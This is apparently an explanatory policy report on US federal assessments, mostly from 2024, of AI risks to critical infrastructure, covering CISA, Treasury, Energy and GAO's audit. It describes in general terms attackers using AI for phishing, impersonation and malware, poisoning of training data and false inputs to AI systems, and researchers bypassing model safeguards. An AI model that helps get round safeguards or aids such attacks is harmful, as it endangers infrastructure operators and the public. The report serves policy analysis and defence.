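# US agency assessments of AI risks to energy, finance and other critical infrastructure

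## What the 2023 order required and how CISA planned to respond

US federal agencies spent much of 2024 assessing how artificial intelligence could affect the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks, water plants and hospitals. President Joe Biden had ordered this work in *Executive Order 14110*, a directive on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 of the order dealt with critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

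The best-known documents from this effort come from three agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a work plan. The Treasury used interviews to collect best practices for banks and other financial firms. The Department of Energy published the summary of an interim risk assessment. These documents are not equally strong evidence, especially on how much AI helps someone attack a power grid or a bank.

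### Sixteen sectors and the agencies that look after them

Congress wrote the legal definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, after the 9/11 attacks. It covers systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. As the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out, the definition is based on the consequences of losing a system, not on how likely anyone is to knock it out. Those consequences proved hard to judge. The first national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and government inspectors found petting zoos and water parks in it.

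Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one lead agency, called its sector risk management agency (SRMA). The pairings below come from CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security (DHS) | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
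| DHS with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| DHS with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

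An SRMA is a sector's everyday contact in the federal government. It helps companies find weak points and helps manage incidents. CISA, part of DHS, coordinates across all the sectors and is the SRMA for eight of them. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so federal plans often depend on whether those companies are willing to spend the money and report their breaches.

The list of sectors has been stable. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that a presidential memorandum of April 2024 added none, although DHS had earlier suggested space and the bioeconomy as candidates. There were still 16 in August 2026, when Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a nonprofit's campaign to add AI. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the framework for government and industry to work together on infrastructure security.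 Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported a proposed replacement in July 2026.

### Uplift

Uplift is the extra capability an attacker gains from AI over what the same attacker could do without it. The term comes from analysts rather than from the agencies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the baseline for this comparison at the search engines, open documents and ordinary software that anyone can already get.

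Suppose a gang emails fake password-reset notices to staff at 100 electricity companies. When it writes the emails by hand, using a search engine to look up names and job titles, it breaks into two companies. With a chatbot, it breaks into six. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected chance of success with AI divided by the expected chance without it, which here is 6% over 2%, or 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot's emails worked no better than the handwritten ones.

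The gang might still have gained in other ways. If the chatbot lets it write to 1,000 companies in the same week, a 2% success rate means 20 break-ins instead of two, even though the ratio hasn't changed. So a good account of uplift has to cover scale and cost as well as the odds of any one attack.

Measuring uplift requires comparing what attackers can do with AI to what they can do without it, so a list of ways they could use AI, however long, does not measure uplift. One way to make the comparison is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with a model and another attempts it without. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a description of AI testing along these lines. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found such research scarce even in 2026, so the agencies could not have drawn on a large body of existing trials in late 2023.

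### What section 4.3(a) told agencies to do

The order gave the biggest task to the SRMAs and other agencies with regulatory authority over critical infrastructure. Within 90 days, and at least once a year after that, each had to give the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of the potential risks of using AI in its sector, and to consider ways of reducing them. The agencies were to coordinate with CISA's director on risks that cross sectors. Independent regulators were encouraged, but not required, to contribute. The first assessments were due on 29 January 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress. This part of the order did not require the assessments to be published, and GAO, citing the potential sensitivity of their contents, did not reveal which agency or sector its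 specific findings concerned.

The order separately gave the Treasury 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to publish a report on best practices for financial institutions in managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks. Finance was the only sector that section 4.3(a) singled out in this way. Because the report only had to cover what firms should do, the Treasury could meet the requirement without estimating how large the risks were.

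DHS had 180 days, until late April 2024, to work on safety and security guidelines for the companies and public bodies that own and operate infrastructure. The guidelines were to incorporate, "as appropriate", the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in January 2023.

Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the president's national security adviser and the director of the White House budget office had to coordinate work across agencies towards making the guidelines, or suitable portions of them, mandatory. Agencies were to "develop and take steps" towards a mandate, by regulation or otherwise, but the order set no deadline for the mandate itself. DHS issued its guidelines on 26 April 2024, so the 240 days ended on 22 December, about a month before the order was revoked.

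Finally, the order required DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board but gave no deadline. This committee of AI experts from companies, universities and government was to advise on security, resilience and incident response where infrastructure uses AI. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) mentions the board in its account of a later DHS document on responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure.

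(Section 4.3 also had a part (b), about defence. It gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix holes in government software, and 270 days to report the results.)

### What the order left out

The instruction for the sector assessments emphasizes AI that infrastructure operators themselves install. Agencies had to include "ways in which deploying AI may make critical infrastructure systems more vulnerable" to breakdowns, physical attacks or cyber attacks. The concern is sensible, because a utility that hands a control decision to a model adds a component that can fail or be hacked. A criminal using a chatbot to attack a utility that has no AI is a separate risk, and section 4.3(a) does not expressly require agencies to measure how much AI helps attackers.

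The phrase "potential risks related to the use of AI" is broad enough to cover an attacker's use, and the word "including" leaves the list open. CISA read the instruction broadly. But other parts of the order show that its drafters could ask about attackers explicitly when they wanted to. Section 4.4 gave DHS 180 days to evaluate the potential for people to misuse AI in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and required it to consult outside testers of AI models. The order's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model includes "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to such weapons for non-experts, which describes uplift without using the word.

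The closest equivalent for infrastructure is in section 4.1(b), outside section 4.3. It gave the Department of Energy 270 days to develop and, as far as funds allowed, carry out a plan for tools to test AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether models could produce outputs that pose threats to critical infrastructure or energy security, among other dangers. Such evaluations would have helped assess uplift, but Energy's plan was due almost six months after the first sector assessments, so it could not have informed them.

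### CISA's roadmap

CISA released its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence on 14 November 2023, fifteen days after the order. In the press release, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), CISA director Jen Easterly called it an "agency-wide plan". The roadmap, since archived, sets out the agency's work for 2023 and 2024. It contains no estimate or test of how much AI helps attackers, and no case of an attacker doing better because of AI.

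In it, CISA (2023) divided its work into five "lines of effort":

1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work, above all in cyber defence.
2. Help government bodies and companies adopt AI systems that are secure.
3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI.
4. Work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public.
5. Hire and train staff who understand AI.

CISA put the order's main requirement under line 2 of its plan rather than line 3. Objective 2.1 repeats, almost word for word, the order's language about deployment making systems more vulnerable. Line 3, where readers would look for material on attackers, has three separate objectives.

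Objective 3.1 is to talk regularly with companies that are building AI tools. CISA planned to keep taking advice from an AI working group that the information technology sector's industry council had set up in March 2023. It would also create JCDC.AI within its existing Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA described the focus of JCDC.AI as threats, vulnerabilities and fixes "affecting AI systems", so its first concern was protecting AI systems rather than protecting infrastructure from AI. CISA also meant to explore joint planning between AI providers and infrastructure operators.

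Objective 3.2 is to share information on AI-driven threats, through JCDC.AI and other groups, with industry, federal agencies and foreign partners.

Under Objective 3.3, "Assess AI risks to critical infrastructure", CISA committed to publishing material that raises awareness of emerging risks and to reviewing risk management methods to find the right analytical framework. So in November 2023 CISA had not yet settled on a way to assess these risks. It assumed that adversaries were adopting AI and that AI was expanding the threat, which may well have been right, but the roadmap offers no evidence for either.

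CISA planned to judge its success on line 3 by the number of publications and engagements that spread awareness of AI risks and better ways of managing them. It expected to run tabletop exercises on AI-enhanced attacks and produce a risk management guide. Counting publications and engagements measures CISA's activity, and the count would rise by the same amount whether AI had tripled attackers' success rate or left it unchanged. CISA partly acknowledged this, warning that good measures of effectiveness are hard to find and promising more specific ones in its annual operating plans.

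### The December 2023 template

The SRMAs couldn't wait for CISA to settle on a framework, because their first assessments were due in January. CISA had already held a workshop with them on 6 November 2023. GAO found that CISA sent them a template in December, with sections for their method, the uses of AI in their sector, the risks and the possible remedies. The accompanying guidance sorted the risks into three categories.

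- Attacks using AI: someone uses AI to plan, automate, improve or scale a cyber or physical attack. The guidance gave the example of social engineering, where an attacker tricks people into revealing sensitive information or doing something that weakens security. The gang with the password-reset emails belongs here.
- Attacks targeting AI systems: someone manipulates an AI system that infrastructure relies on. An intruder might feed false sensor readings to a model that watches a pipeline for leaks, so that a real leak raises no alarm. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the version of the categories that DHS published in April 2024, also lists interrupting an AI service and extracting the model itself.
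- Failures in AI design and implementation: the AI malfunctions and there is no attacker at all. A model that has only ever seen mild winters might badly underestimate electricity demand in a cold snap. Hogan Lovells mentions this sort of brittleness, along with poor maintenance and staff who trust a system too much or too little.

Most SRMAs told GAO that they had followed this guidance and template, so the categories shaped nearly all of the later work. The categories also partly corrected the order's omission by giving attackers' use of AI a separate heading.

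The template did not call for an estimate of how likely any given attack was, which was one of several gaps GAO later found in it. Nor did it call for an estimate of how much AI had increased that likelihood. An agency could complete the part on attacks using AI by writing that criminals might use chatbots for phishing, without considering how successful the same criminals would have been with a search engine.

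## Treasury's report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, March 2024

U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) is the best-practice report on finance that section 4.3 required. It came out on 27 March 2024, a day before the deadline. Treasury sent its formal risk assessment of the sector to DHS as a separate document, and GAO found that all the SRMAs had submitted their assessments.

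### Forty-two interviews

Most of the Treasury's evidence about attackers comes from 42 in-depth interviews in late 2023. Officials spoke to financial firms of all sizes, from global banks to credit unions, and to technology companies, trade associations, consultants, and sellers of anti-fraud and security products. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, also wrote a paper on the subject, which the Treasury included as an annex.

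Interviews are a sensible way to collect best practices, because the people who defend banks know how they work. Interviews are much less useful for learning how far AI helps attackers. A bank sees the phishing emails that reach its staff, but it often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote them, and it never sees the emails that the same criminals would have sent without one. Some interviewees also had interests that could bias their answers. A company that sells AI-based defences gains if the threat sounds serious, and a bank may prefer to tell the government that its existing controls are adequate.

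The U.S. Treasury wrote that its observations reflect participants' perceptions and are "not intended as an authoritative assessment" of how firms use AI. Participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and one avoided the term, preferring "augmented intelligence".

### What attackers could do with AI

The U.S. Treasury listed four uses of AI by attackers: social engineering, writing malware and other code, finding vulnerabilities, and disinformation. All four belong in CISA's category of attacks using AI.

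Of these threats, interviewees had the most experience with social engineering. Financial firms reported that sophisticated attempts had grown in scope and scale. A language model can write fluently in many languages, imitate a colleague or customer, and work in details from the target's social media posts. A patient fraudster could always do this by hand for one wealthy customer, but a model makes each message less work, so it becomes worthwhile to target many more people. The industry council's paper mentions criminals using modified open models, such as one called WormGPT, to produce phishing emails with fewer of the typos that had made fakes easier to spot.

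Generative AI might help malware developers mainly by letting them write new programs, or new versions of old ones, more quickly. Many security tools compare files with a database of known malware, and a slightly altered program may not match anything in it. The Treasury also included fake bank websites in this category, since an attacker can use AI to copy a real site and collect customers' passwords.

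Attackers can also search for weaknesses faster with AI tools that developers use to test their own systems. Interviewees worried about this mostly in combination with faster coding, because attackers who find a weakness sooner and exploit it faster may get in before a bank has installed a fix.

Treasury covered disinformation in the least detail of the four threats. An attacker could spread false stories about a bank while attacking it, and AI-generated text, images, audio and video could make those stories more believable and help them reach more people. Treasury gave no example of this happening to a financial firm.

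AI companies had said publicly that their models had safeguards against malicious use, but the U.S. Treasury noted that researchers had already bypassed some of them. Treasury described these four uses almost entirely in terms of what attackers "can", "could" or "might" do, and it did not estimate how many more attacks would succeed because of them.

### An advantage "at least initially"

The U.S. Treasury came closest to judging how much AI helps attackers in its executive summary. It wrote that as advanced AI tools spread, attackers who use them will probably have the advantage, "at least initially", by outpacing and outnumbering their targets. Elsewhere it wrote that generative AI can give existing attackers complex capabilities that only the best-resourced used to have, and can help less skilled ones build simple attacks that work. If that is right, a mid-sized criminal gang could do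 things that used to require the budget of a state intelligence service.

The interviewees made milder claims. The body of the report attributes the belief that attackers will get an early upper hand to "some experts" at financial institutions. "Many" thought that most of the risks from AI tools were ordinary software vulnerabilities, which attackers would exploit in familiar ways. Many participants also expected AI to affect only the less sophisticated kinds of malware at first, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about the best-resourced attackers. Most representatives of financial firms said that the successful attacks so far had mainly been social engineering and identity spoofing, where an attacker pretends to be someone else.

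The executive summary therefore presents a view held by only some interviewees as the Treasury's own forecast. Readers also can't tell how many people "some" and "many" stand for, since the split could be five against thirty or fifteen against twenty.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a familiar kind of risk can still grow. If a chatbot lets a gang send ten times as many phishing emails, staff training and email filters are still the right defences, but they have ten times as many emails to stop.

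Whether firms can manage AI-related risks "like other IT systems", as many industry experts told the Treasury, depends on how much time AI saves attackers, and nobody had measured that. For example, if a bank takes 30 days to install a fix for a newly discovered flaw and attackers need 45 days to work out how to exploit it, the bank is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the bank is exposed for 20 days, even though the flaw and the fix are unchanged.

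The industry council's paper contains an interesting concession here. Its drafters wrote that overall levels of malicious activity "might appear static", though they thought the reality could be more nuanced, because the work of sophisticated attackers is hard to detect. That may be so. But a flat level of activity is also what one would expect to see if AI had not yet helped attackers very much. (The Treasury itself noted that cybersecurity incidents were increasing every year, but it did not attribute the increase to AI.)

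It also gave no estimate of how long "initially" might last. In June 2026, more than two years later, PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026) covered a warning from five intelligence agencies that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop.

### Fake voices and large totals

Impersonation was the threat for which the U.S. Treasury had actual cases. In 2019, fraudsters reportedly used AI to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive and asked a British subsidiary to pay a supplier. The subsidiary lost nearly $250,000. The fraudsters tried again but failed to deceive the staff. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million to fraudsters who posed as the company's chief financial officer on a video call. The Treasury concluded that even live video of a known client may no longer be enough to verify their identity.

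These two cases show that the method can work and that one success can be very expensive for the victim, but they don't show how often it works. Criminals were already good at impersonating executives before they had AI. The FBI put cumulative losses from business email compromise, where fraudsters use an email account to trick a company into sending money, at over $50 billion by the end of 2022. Measuring how much AI adds would require knowing how much more money criminals make with a fake voice than with a well-written email.

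Several much larger numbers appear near these cases in the report, but they do not measure the cost of AI fraud.

| Amount | What it counts | Does it isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $250,000 (2019) | One transfer after a call in a fake voice | Yes |
| $25 million (2024) | One employee's transfers after a fake video call | Yes |
| $6 billion (2016) | Estimated cost to US lenders of synthetic identity fraud | No |
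| Over $50 billion (total to end of 2022) | Business email compromise | No |
| $212 billion (2021) | Suspicious activity related to identity | No |

The $212 billion figure comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau to which financial firms must report suspicious activity. About 42% of the 3.8 million reports they filed in 2021 involved identity, and the figure is the value of the activity in those reports, not the amount stolen. It covers every kind of identity trick, including the use of stolen passwords, and dates from the year before ChatGPT's release. The Treasury used it as the starting point for its forecast that such activity would probably grow as generative AI made it cheaper and easier.

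Synthetic identities raise the same problem. Fraudsters invent a person, usually by combining several real people's personal data, behave like a good customer for a while, then take out large loans and disappear. A survey by Wakefield Research found that this kind of fraud had grown by 17% over the two years to October 2023. The Treasury noted that the researchers could not tie the growth to AI.

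A national figure for AI-related fraud became available only after the Treasury report. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to cyber-enabled crime that year. These figures don't measure how much AI added to fraud, since some of those scams would have succeeded without it.

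### Large banks and small ones

How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the defender. One large firm told the U.S. Treasury that it had cut fraud by an estimated 50% using AI models it trained entirely on its own historical data. Another said it had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention.

Smaller firms told the Treasury that they lacked the data to build their own fraud models, even if they could find the money and staff, so they depend on outside suppliers. A fraud model's accuracy depends on the number and variety of past examples it learns from. A bank with tens of millions of customers has seen most tricks thousands of times, while a credit union with one branch may have seen a particular trick twice or never. Some smaller firms also had trouble getting their own data back from the companies that run their core banking software.

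Pooling data would help, but firms share little of it. Although the sector has had a centre for sharing information on cyber threats since 1999, the Treasury found no clearinghouse for fraud data that could share it quickly and serve firms of every size. Fraud records are also difficult to share because they contain customers' transactions and personal behaviour.

The Treasury expected that fraud blocked by large firms would probably move to smaller ones, so the 50% reduction may overstate the benefit to the sector as a whole. Suppose a large bank cuts its annual fraud losses from $100 million to $50 million, and fraudsters then take $30 million more from credit unions. The sector has saved only $20 million, and the credit unions are worse off. The Treasury had no data on how much fraud moves in this way, and the 50% is one firm's own estimate. Several interviewees thought the gap between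 large and small firms might eventually push the industry to consolidate into larger institutions.

### What the Treasury recommended

The report imposes no requirements and neither endorses nor discourages the use of AI in finance, according to the U.S. Treasury's press release, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024).

The U.S. Treasury advised firms to strengthen their identity checks against impersonation. Many banks recognise customers by voice, face or typing rhythm, all of which AI can imitate. A hardware security key or a passkey in a phone app instead proves that the person holds a particular device. The Treasury noted that government standards experts had advised against text-message codes several years earlier. It also warned firms not to switch off checks that run in the background on a customer's location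 and device.

This is good advice for protecting accounts, but it would not necessarily have stopped either of the two frauds above, because in both a real employee sent the money and could have passed a passkey check. The less technical suggestion that firms train all their staff to recognise malicious activity that may involve AI is more relevant here.

For AI systems that firms run themselves, the Treasury's main recommendation is to apply at least the same security as to any other computer system. A bank that forbids staff to paste customer records into a search engine, for example, should also forbid pasting them into a chatbot. The Treasury also noted that AI is more exposed than ordinary software because an attacker who corrupts the data used to train and test it can change how it behaves. Firms should therefore protect training data as carefully as live customer data and ask suppliers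 where their training data comes from. The Treasury suggested a standard "nutrition label" that would list a model's data sources.

To help smaller firms, the Treasury promised to work with the American Bankers Association, which was developing an exchange for fraud information. The Treasury also suggested that the government could contribute its historical fraud reports. One Treasury bureau had already recovered over $375 million in fiscal year 2023 after adding AI to its fraud detection. Gold Eagle, a later hub for banks, collects information about software vulnerabilities, as Pape (2026) explained in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*.

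The report also proposed a shared vocabulary for AI and a financial version of the AI Risk Management Framework. Both proposals outlasted the executive order. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) reported that Treasury released them in February 2026 as the first of six planned resources.

### The December 2024 follow-up

Nine months after the March report, the Treasury published a broader one, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024). It summarises 103 comment letters from financial firms, consumer groups, technology companies and others, and mostly concerns privacy, biased lending decisions and gaps in regulation. According to a footnote, cybersecurity is not the focus because the Treasury had already dealt with it elsewhere.

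A short passage on illicit finance returns to attackers. Multiple respondents said criminals increasingly use AI to fake identity documents and get past the checks for new customers, or to talk customer service staff into giving them access to other people's accounts. Respondents also warned that generative AI could "supercharge" phishing. Jensen and Laxton gave no figures for any of this, so the letters add opinions to those from the 42 interviews but don't make it easier to estimate how much AI helps attackers.

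The follow-up covers in more detail a risk that doesn't involve an attacker. Respondents pointed out that many financial applications may come to run on a few models from a few companies, so an interruption at one supplier could disrupt firms across the financial system. Jensen and Laxton recommended that agencies and the industry consider monitoring this concentration. They also proposed sharing more information about AI in finance, alongside the forum on AI and cybersecurity that the Treasury had recommended in March.

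## Energy's assessment, the cross-sector guidelines and the audit of all seventeen assessments, 2024

The Department of Energy went further than the Treasury by publishing a summary of its risk assessment. According to *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), the department's cybersecurity office worked on the assessment with partners in the energy sector. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre best known for designing nuclear weapons, supported the work. Energy had the same 90 days as the other SRMAs and called the result interim. It released the summary on 29 April 2024 and promised listening sessions that summer and an updated assessment by the end of the year.

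The Department of Energy sorted the risks into four categories: AI that fails by accident, attacks on AI systems, "hostile applications" of AI by attackers, and tampering with the software supply chain behind an AI system. The first three correspond to CISA's categories. A supply chain compromise happens before a utility installs anything, such as when someone tampers with a model the utility later downloads. DHS didn't give this risk its own category, and Hogan Lovells lists supply chain vulnerabilities under failures in design and implementation.

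### What hostile applications would change for an attacker

Hostile applications are Energy's equivalent of attacks using AI. Energy's examples range from searching documents to operating autonomous devices, and they help an attacker in quite different ways. (The illustrations below are invented.)

An attacker could use AI to search documents for weaknesses. Utilities and their regulators publish many documents, including planning applications, maps, tenders and job adverts that name the control software a new engineer must know. A language model saves weeks of reading, so the attacker can look into fifty utilities instead of one and pick the weakest.

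AI might infer important details that an operator has withheld from public documents, using the information that remains. Suppose a utility keeps a transformer's capacity secret but publishes hourly electricity demand for the district the transformer serves. A model trained on similar districts might estimate the capacity well enough to show whether neighbouring transformers could take over if this one failed. Withholding such details would then protect the utility less than it used to.

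To follow up on this problem, the Department of Energy said it would examine with the industry how publicly available energy data affects operators' security, "including when potentially leveraged using AI-enabled tools". This is one of the easier places to measure uplift from AI. Researchers could give two teams the same public files, let only one use AI, and count how many withheld facts each works out correctly.

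Attackers could also use models to design an attack. Someone who wants to cause a large blackout needs to know which few pieces of equipment matter most, and can't experiment on the real grid without the operators noticing. On a simulated grid, they can try thousands of combinations overnight. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) suggested that better insight into which systems to disrupt could be among the more transformative uses of AI for attackers. The report came out of a workshop held in June 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with funding from Microsoft.

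Someone attacking a substation with a drone usually needs a radio link to steer it, and defenders may be able to jam or trace that link. An autonomous device doesn't need the link, and one person could launch several at once.

Adaptive malware would help attackers with a difficulty specific to operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as substations and pipelines. These systems vary widely from site to site, so malware written for one utility's controllers may do nothing at another's. With malware that adapted to each system, attackers would need less advance research and could reuse the same program at other sites.

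Finally, AI could help an intruder evade detection. Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when network activity looks unusual, so an intruder who can imitate normal activity can stay longer. This would be especially useful to hackers who break in long before they plan to attack, because they have to stay hidden until then, possibly for years. GAO cites a February 2024 advisory in which US agencies and their foreign partners warned that hackers sponsored by China were trying to get into infrastructure systems in advance so that they could attack during a crisis.

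### Novices and experts

Energy said that AI may let less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them, and may let skilled attackers do more than before. The Treasury had said much the same about finance a month earlier.

AI could help both novice and expert attackers, but the consequences would differ. If it mostly helps novices, utilities should expect more attacks of familiar kinds, and basic precautions like software updates and staff training become more valuable. If it mostly helps experts, the number of attacks might hardly change while the worst ones become more damaging. Several of Energy's examples seem to fit experts better. A novice can ask a chatbot to read planning documents, but building a realistic simulation of a power grid, or malware that adapts to unfamiliar controllers, still takes a lot of skill even with AI's help.

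Energy gave no probabilities for these risks. Saying that attackers "may" be able to do something is consistent with a chance this year of one in ten or one in a million. A national laboratory is well placed to judge whether an attack is technically possible, so the list of hostile applications is worth taking seriously. But technical possibility does not show how often anyone would attempt such an attack, or how much more often it would succeed with AI.

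Crichton and colleagues were somewhat less alarmed. They agreed that AI tools lower the barrier to entry for attackers, but thought adding AI "does not necessarily present a novel threat", since capable and motivated hackers already target infrastructure. Researchers had seen attackers trying out generative AI for scripting, reconnaissance, translation and social engineering. Crichton and colleagues judged this fairly useful to attackers but not necessarily transformative. They also warned that AI agents, which can break an instruction into steps and carry them out with other software, might soon be used for cyber attacks. None of this is a measurement either, but observations of real attackers are a better starting point than a list of possibilities.

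### Risks that utilities can manage

The Department of Energy was more confident about AI that the energy sector itself deploys, and found that most of the risks from this use can be mitigated. It expected AI to benefit nearly every aspect of the sector and identified ten broad sets of applications. It concluded that operators need regularly updated best-practice guidance.

This reassurance doesn't extend to hostile uses of AI. A utility that worries a forecasting model is unreliable can test it, keep a human in charge of the final decision or not buy it, but it has no such choices about the AI that attackers use.

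Crichton and colleagues noticed that Energy's summary discussed deploying AI to direct or assist the control of energy infrastructure without specifying whether it meant generative AI or older kinds of model. The difference matters to a risk assessor because an older model that forecasts demand, for example, produces a number that engineers can compare with actual demand. A generative model can produce almost any text, including confident-sounding nonsense, and nobody can test it on every input it might receive. The same researchers found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT) among the uses they reviewed.

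### The cross-sector guidelines

DHS released its safety and security guidelines on the same day as Energy's summary. DHS (2024) presented them together with a separate report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CISA led the drafting and began by reviewing the assessments the SRMAs had submitted in January, so the guidelines are one of the few public sources on what the other sectors reported.

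The review's main finding about attackers was that agencies consistently saw AI as a potential way for adversaries to "expand and enhance" their current cyber tactics. That is, the agencies mostly expected more and better versions of existing attacks.

The consistency among the seventeen assessments is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were not independent. CISA had already told the SRMAs in its guidance that AI could enhance and scale attacks, so agencies that reported the same thing were partly repeating CISA's definition.

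The review gave more detail about the AI that infrastructure operators use. Agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses. By GAO's totals, the most common types were understanding operations better and improving performance, with 22 uses each, and the least common was physical security, with five. Sectors had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* adds that predictive AI was the most common kind and that most assessments reported growing adoption.

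However, Crichton and colleagues found that DHS had categorised the uses without specifying what they were. In their wider research, many reported uses lacked details needed to assess risk, such as whether an organisation was running a system in production or only testing it in a laboratory. For example, a leak detector that controls a valve and one that exists only in a research paper might each count as one use.

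The guidelines give operators four tasks, taken from the AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. For "measure", operators should find repeatable methods and metrics for tracking AI risks, which the federal agencies had not managed to do themselves.

### What the auditors found

GAO examined all the first-round assessments and published its results on 18 December 2024. Nine agencies had produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and another for elections, which is part of the government facilities sector. GAO drew six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk, checked them with experts inside and outside GAO, and rated each assessment on all six.

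| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified mitigations | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To identify potential risks fully, an agency had to cover threats, weak points, likelihood and the amount of harm. Most agencies covered all of these except likelihood, which only one assessment included. That assessment did not fully meet the requirement either, so it must have fallen short on another element.

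No assessment measured the level of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Without this measurement, agencies also struggled to match mitigations to risks, because they couldn't tell which risks most needed them. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but didn't name them. Another listed mitigations for attacks using AI without connecting them to particular risks.

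GAO withheld the detailed results for individual sectors but published each sector's totals, which are enough to work out some of the results. Energy's assessment had one of the better totals, with three activities fully addressed, two partially addressed and one missed. The one it missed must be evaluating the level of risk, because every assessment missed that. No assessment fully addressed identifying risks or matching mitigations to them, so those must be the two that Energy partially addressed. It therefore fully addressed the other three, which were documenting its method, identifying uses of AI and identifying mitigations.

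The Treasury's assessment of financial services scored two in each column. By the same reasoning, it did not evaluate the level of risk or match mitigations to risks, and it only partially documented its method. The government facilities assessment did worst, and was the only one rated "not addressed" for potential risks and for mitigations.

### Why likelihood matters

Suppose a utility faces two threats, a phishing attack on its billing system that would cost $2 million and an attack on its substations that would cost $500 million. Both figures are invented.

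| Threat | Cost | Yearly likelihood without AI | Yearly likelihood with AI | Expected yearly loss without AI | Expected yearly loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $2 million | 10% | 40% | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Substations | $500 million | 0.5% | 1% | $2.5 million | $5 million |

One simple measure of risk is the expected yearly loss, which is an attack's cost multiplied by its likelihood. AI makes the phishing attack four times as likely and the substation attack only twice as likely, but it adds more to the expected loss from the substation attack ($2.5 million a year) than from phishing ($0.6 million). The utility should therefore worry more about AI's effect on the substation threat.

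If the substation attack were much rarer, with a yearly likelihood of 0.01% without AI and 0.02% with it, AI would still double the likelihood but would add only $50,000 a year to the expected loss. Phishing would then be the bigger concern by a wide margin, even though the cost of each kind of attack would be unchanged.

Most of the 2024 assessments had the equivalent of the first two columns, the threat and the harm. With only those, the utility can't rank the two threats or tell how much AI has added to either.

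GAO's test was also easier than this example in one respect. An agency could have passed it by giving a single likelihood for each threat, say 40% for phishing. Measuring uplift requires two likelihoods, one with AI and one without. None of GAO's six activities required that comparison, so an assessment with a perfect score might still have left the uplift unknown.

### Why the assessments fell short

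The agencies told GAO that the 90-day deadline had been a significant challenge. Most also said that AI uses were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses or risks in their sectors. CISA officials added that the shortage of historical data might continue.

The lack of data is the best of these excuses. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of many fires, but nobody has records of hundreds of AI-assisted attacks on substations, so an exact percentage would have been misleading. Still, agencies could have given a wide range, or ranked threats by likelihood and explained the ranking, which the next year's assessors could then have corrected.

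Incomplete guidance was another cause. CISA's template had left out likelihood, the level of risk and the matching of mitigations to risks, so an agency could follow it fully and still omit half of the activities GAO checked for. The other agencies can reasonably blame CISA for some of this, but CISA has less of an excuse because it was responsible for nine of the 17 assessments.

CISA improved the template in August 2024. The new version covered matching mitigations to uses of AI and expressing risks as percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. A broader DHS framework on responsibilities for AI, published that November, covered the amount of harm but left out likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the updates with every SRMA, since CISA had not made clear whether the next round of guidance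 would go to all of them.
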